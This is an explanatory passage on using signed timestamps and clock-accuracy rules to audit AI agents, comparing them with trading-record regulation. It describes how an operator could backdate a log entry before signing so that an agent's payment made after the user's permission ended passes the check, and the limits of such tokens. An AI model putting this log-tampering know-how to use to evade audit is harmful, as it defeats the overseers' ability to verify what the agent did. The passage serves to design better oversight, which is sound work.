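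A token proves only that a particular version of the log existed by the time of signing. Suppose an agent makes a payment at 09:10, ten minutes after the user's permission ended. At 09:50 the operator changes the recorded time to 08:55, and at 10:00 obtains a token for the whole log. The token is valid, but it only makes changes after signing detectable, so the false entry passes the check. The token also can't show whether the operator left out an event or obtained a second token for a different version of the log.

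More frequent signing leaves less time for such changes. With a token every minute, the operator would have had to alter the entry within a minute of the payment. The logging software can also copy each token into the next entry, which proves that it wrote that entry after the token was issued. The following token then sets the latest time at which the software could have written the entry. These limits apply only to when the entry was written, and the event it records may have happened earlier or not at all.

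The limit on ordering trading records also applies to tokens. RFC 3161 lets an authority guarantee the order of its own tokens. Without that guarantee, the order of two tokens is certain only if their times differ by more than the sum of their stated accuracies, which is two seconds if each is accurate to one second.

### Whether AI oversight needs a clock rule

The main argument for a clock rule is that different organisations often record an agent's action and the approval for it. Suppose a user approves a payment at 09:00 and the agent pays at 09:03. If the approval service's clock is five minutes fast, the service records the approval at 09:05, and the agent appears to have paid without permission. Signed timestamps would not prevent this mistake if the service took the time of approval from its own clock. If both organisations had to keep their clocks within a second of UTC, their records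 would show events three minutes apart in the correct order.

The objection is that accuracy costs money and many investigations don't need it. At 20 parts per million, an ordinary oscillator drifts by 100 microseconds in five seconds, by 50 ms in 42 minutes and by one second in about 14 hours. The strictest limit therefore requires specialised equipment and constant correction. One company that hoped to run a consolidated tape told ESMA that leading cloud providers did not offer the accuracy ESMA proposed, and asked to use NTP for the first five years. ESMA refused because it wanted consistent clocks across the market. Most AI agents run in the cloud, so an equally strict rule for them could be expensive. It would also achieve little for systems that screen job applications, because an error of several minutes would seldom affect an investigation.

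The objection is convincing against microsecond or millisecond limits, but much weaker against a limit of one second, which ordinary NTP can normally meet at little cost. Trading law already makes this distinction by allowing one second where people negotiate by voice. An AI rule could likewise allow one second for approvals and payments, and a minute or more where the order of events across organisations doesn't matter.

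The duties to document and report would probably be more useful than the limit itself. An operator could record where each machine gets its time, at what point the software applies a timestamp, and when the clock jumped and by how much. This would take some staff time but little new hardware. An investigator could then correct entries misdated by a clock jump, even one of several months.
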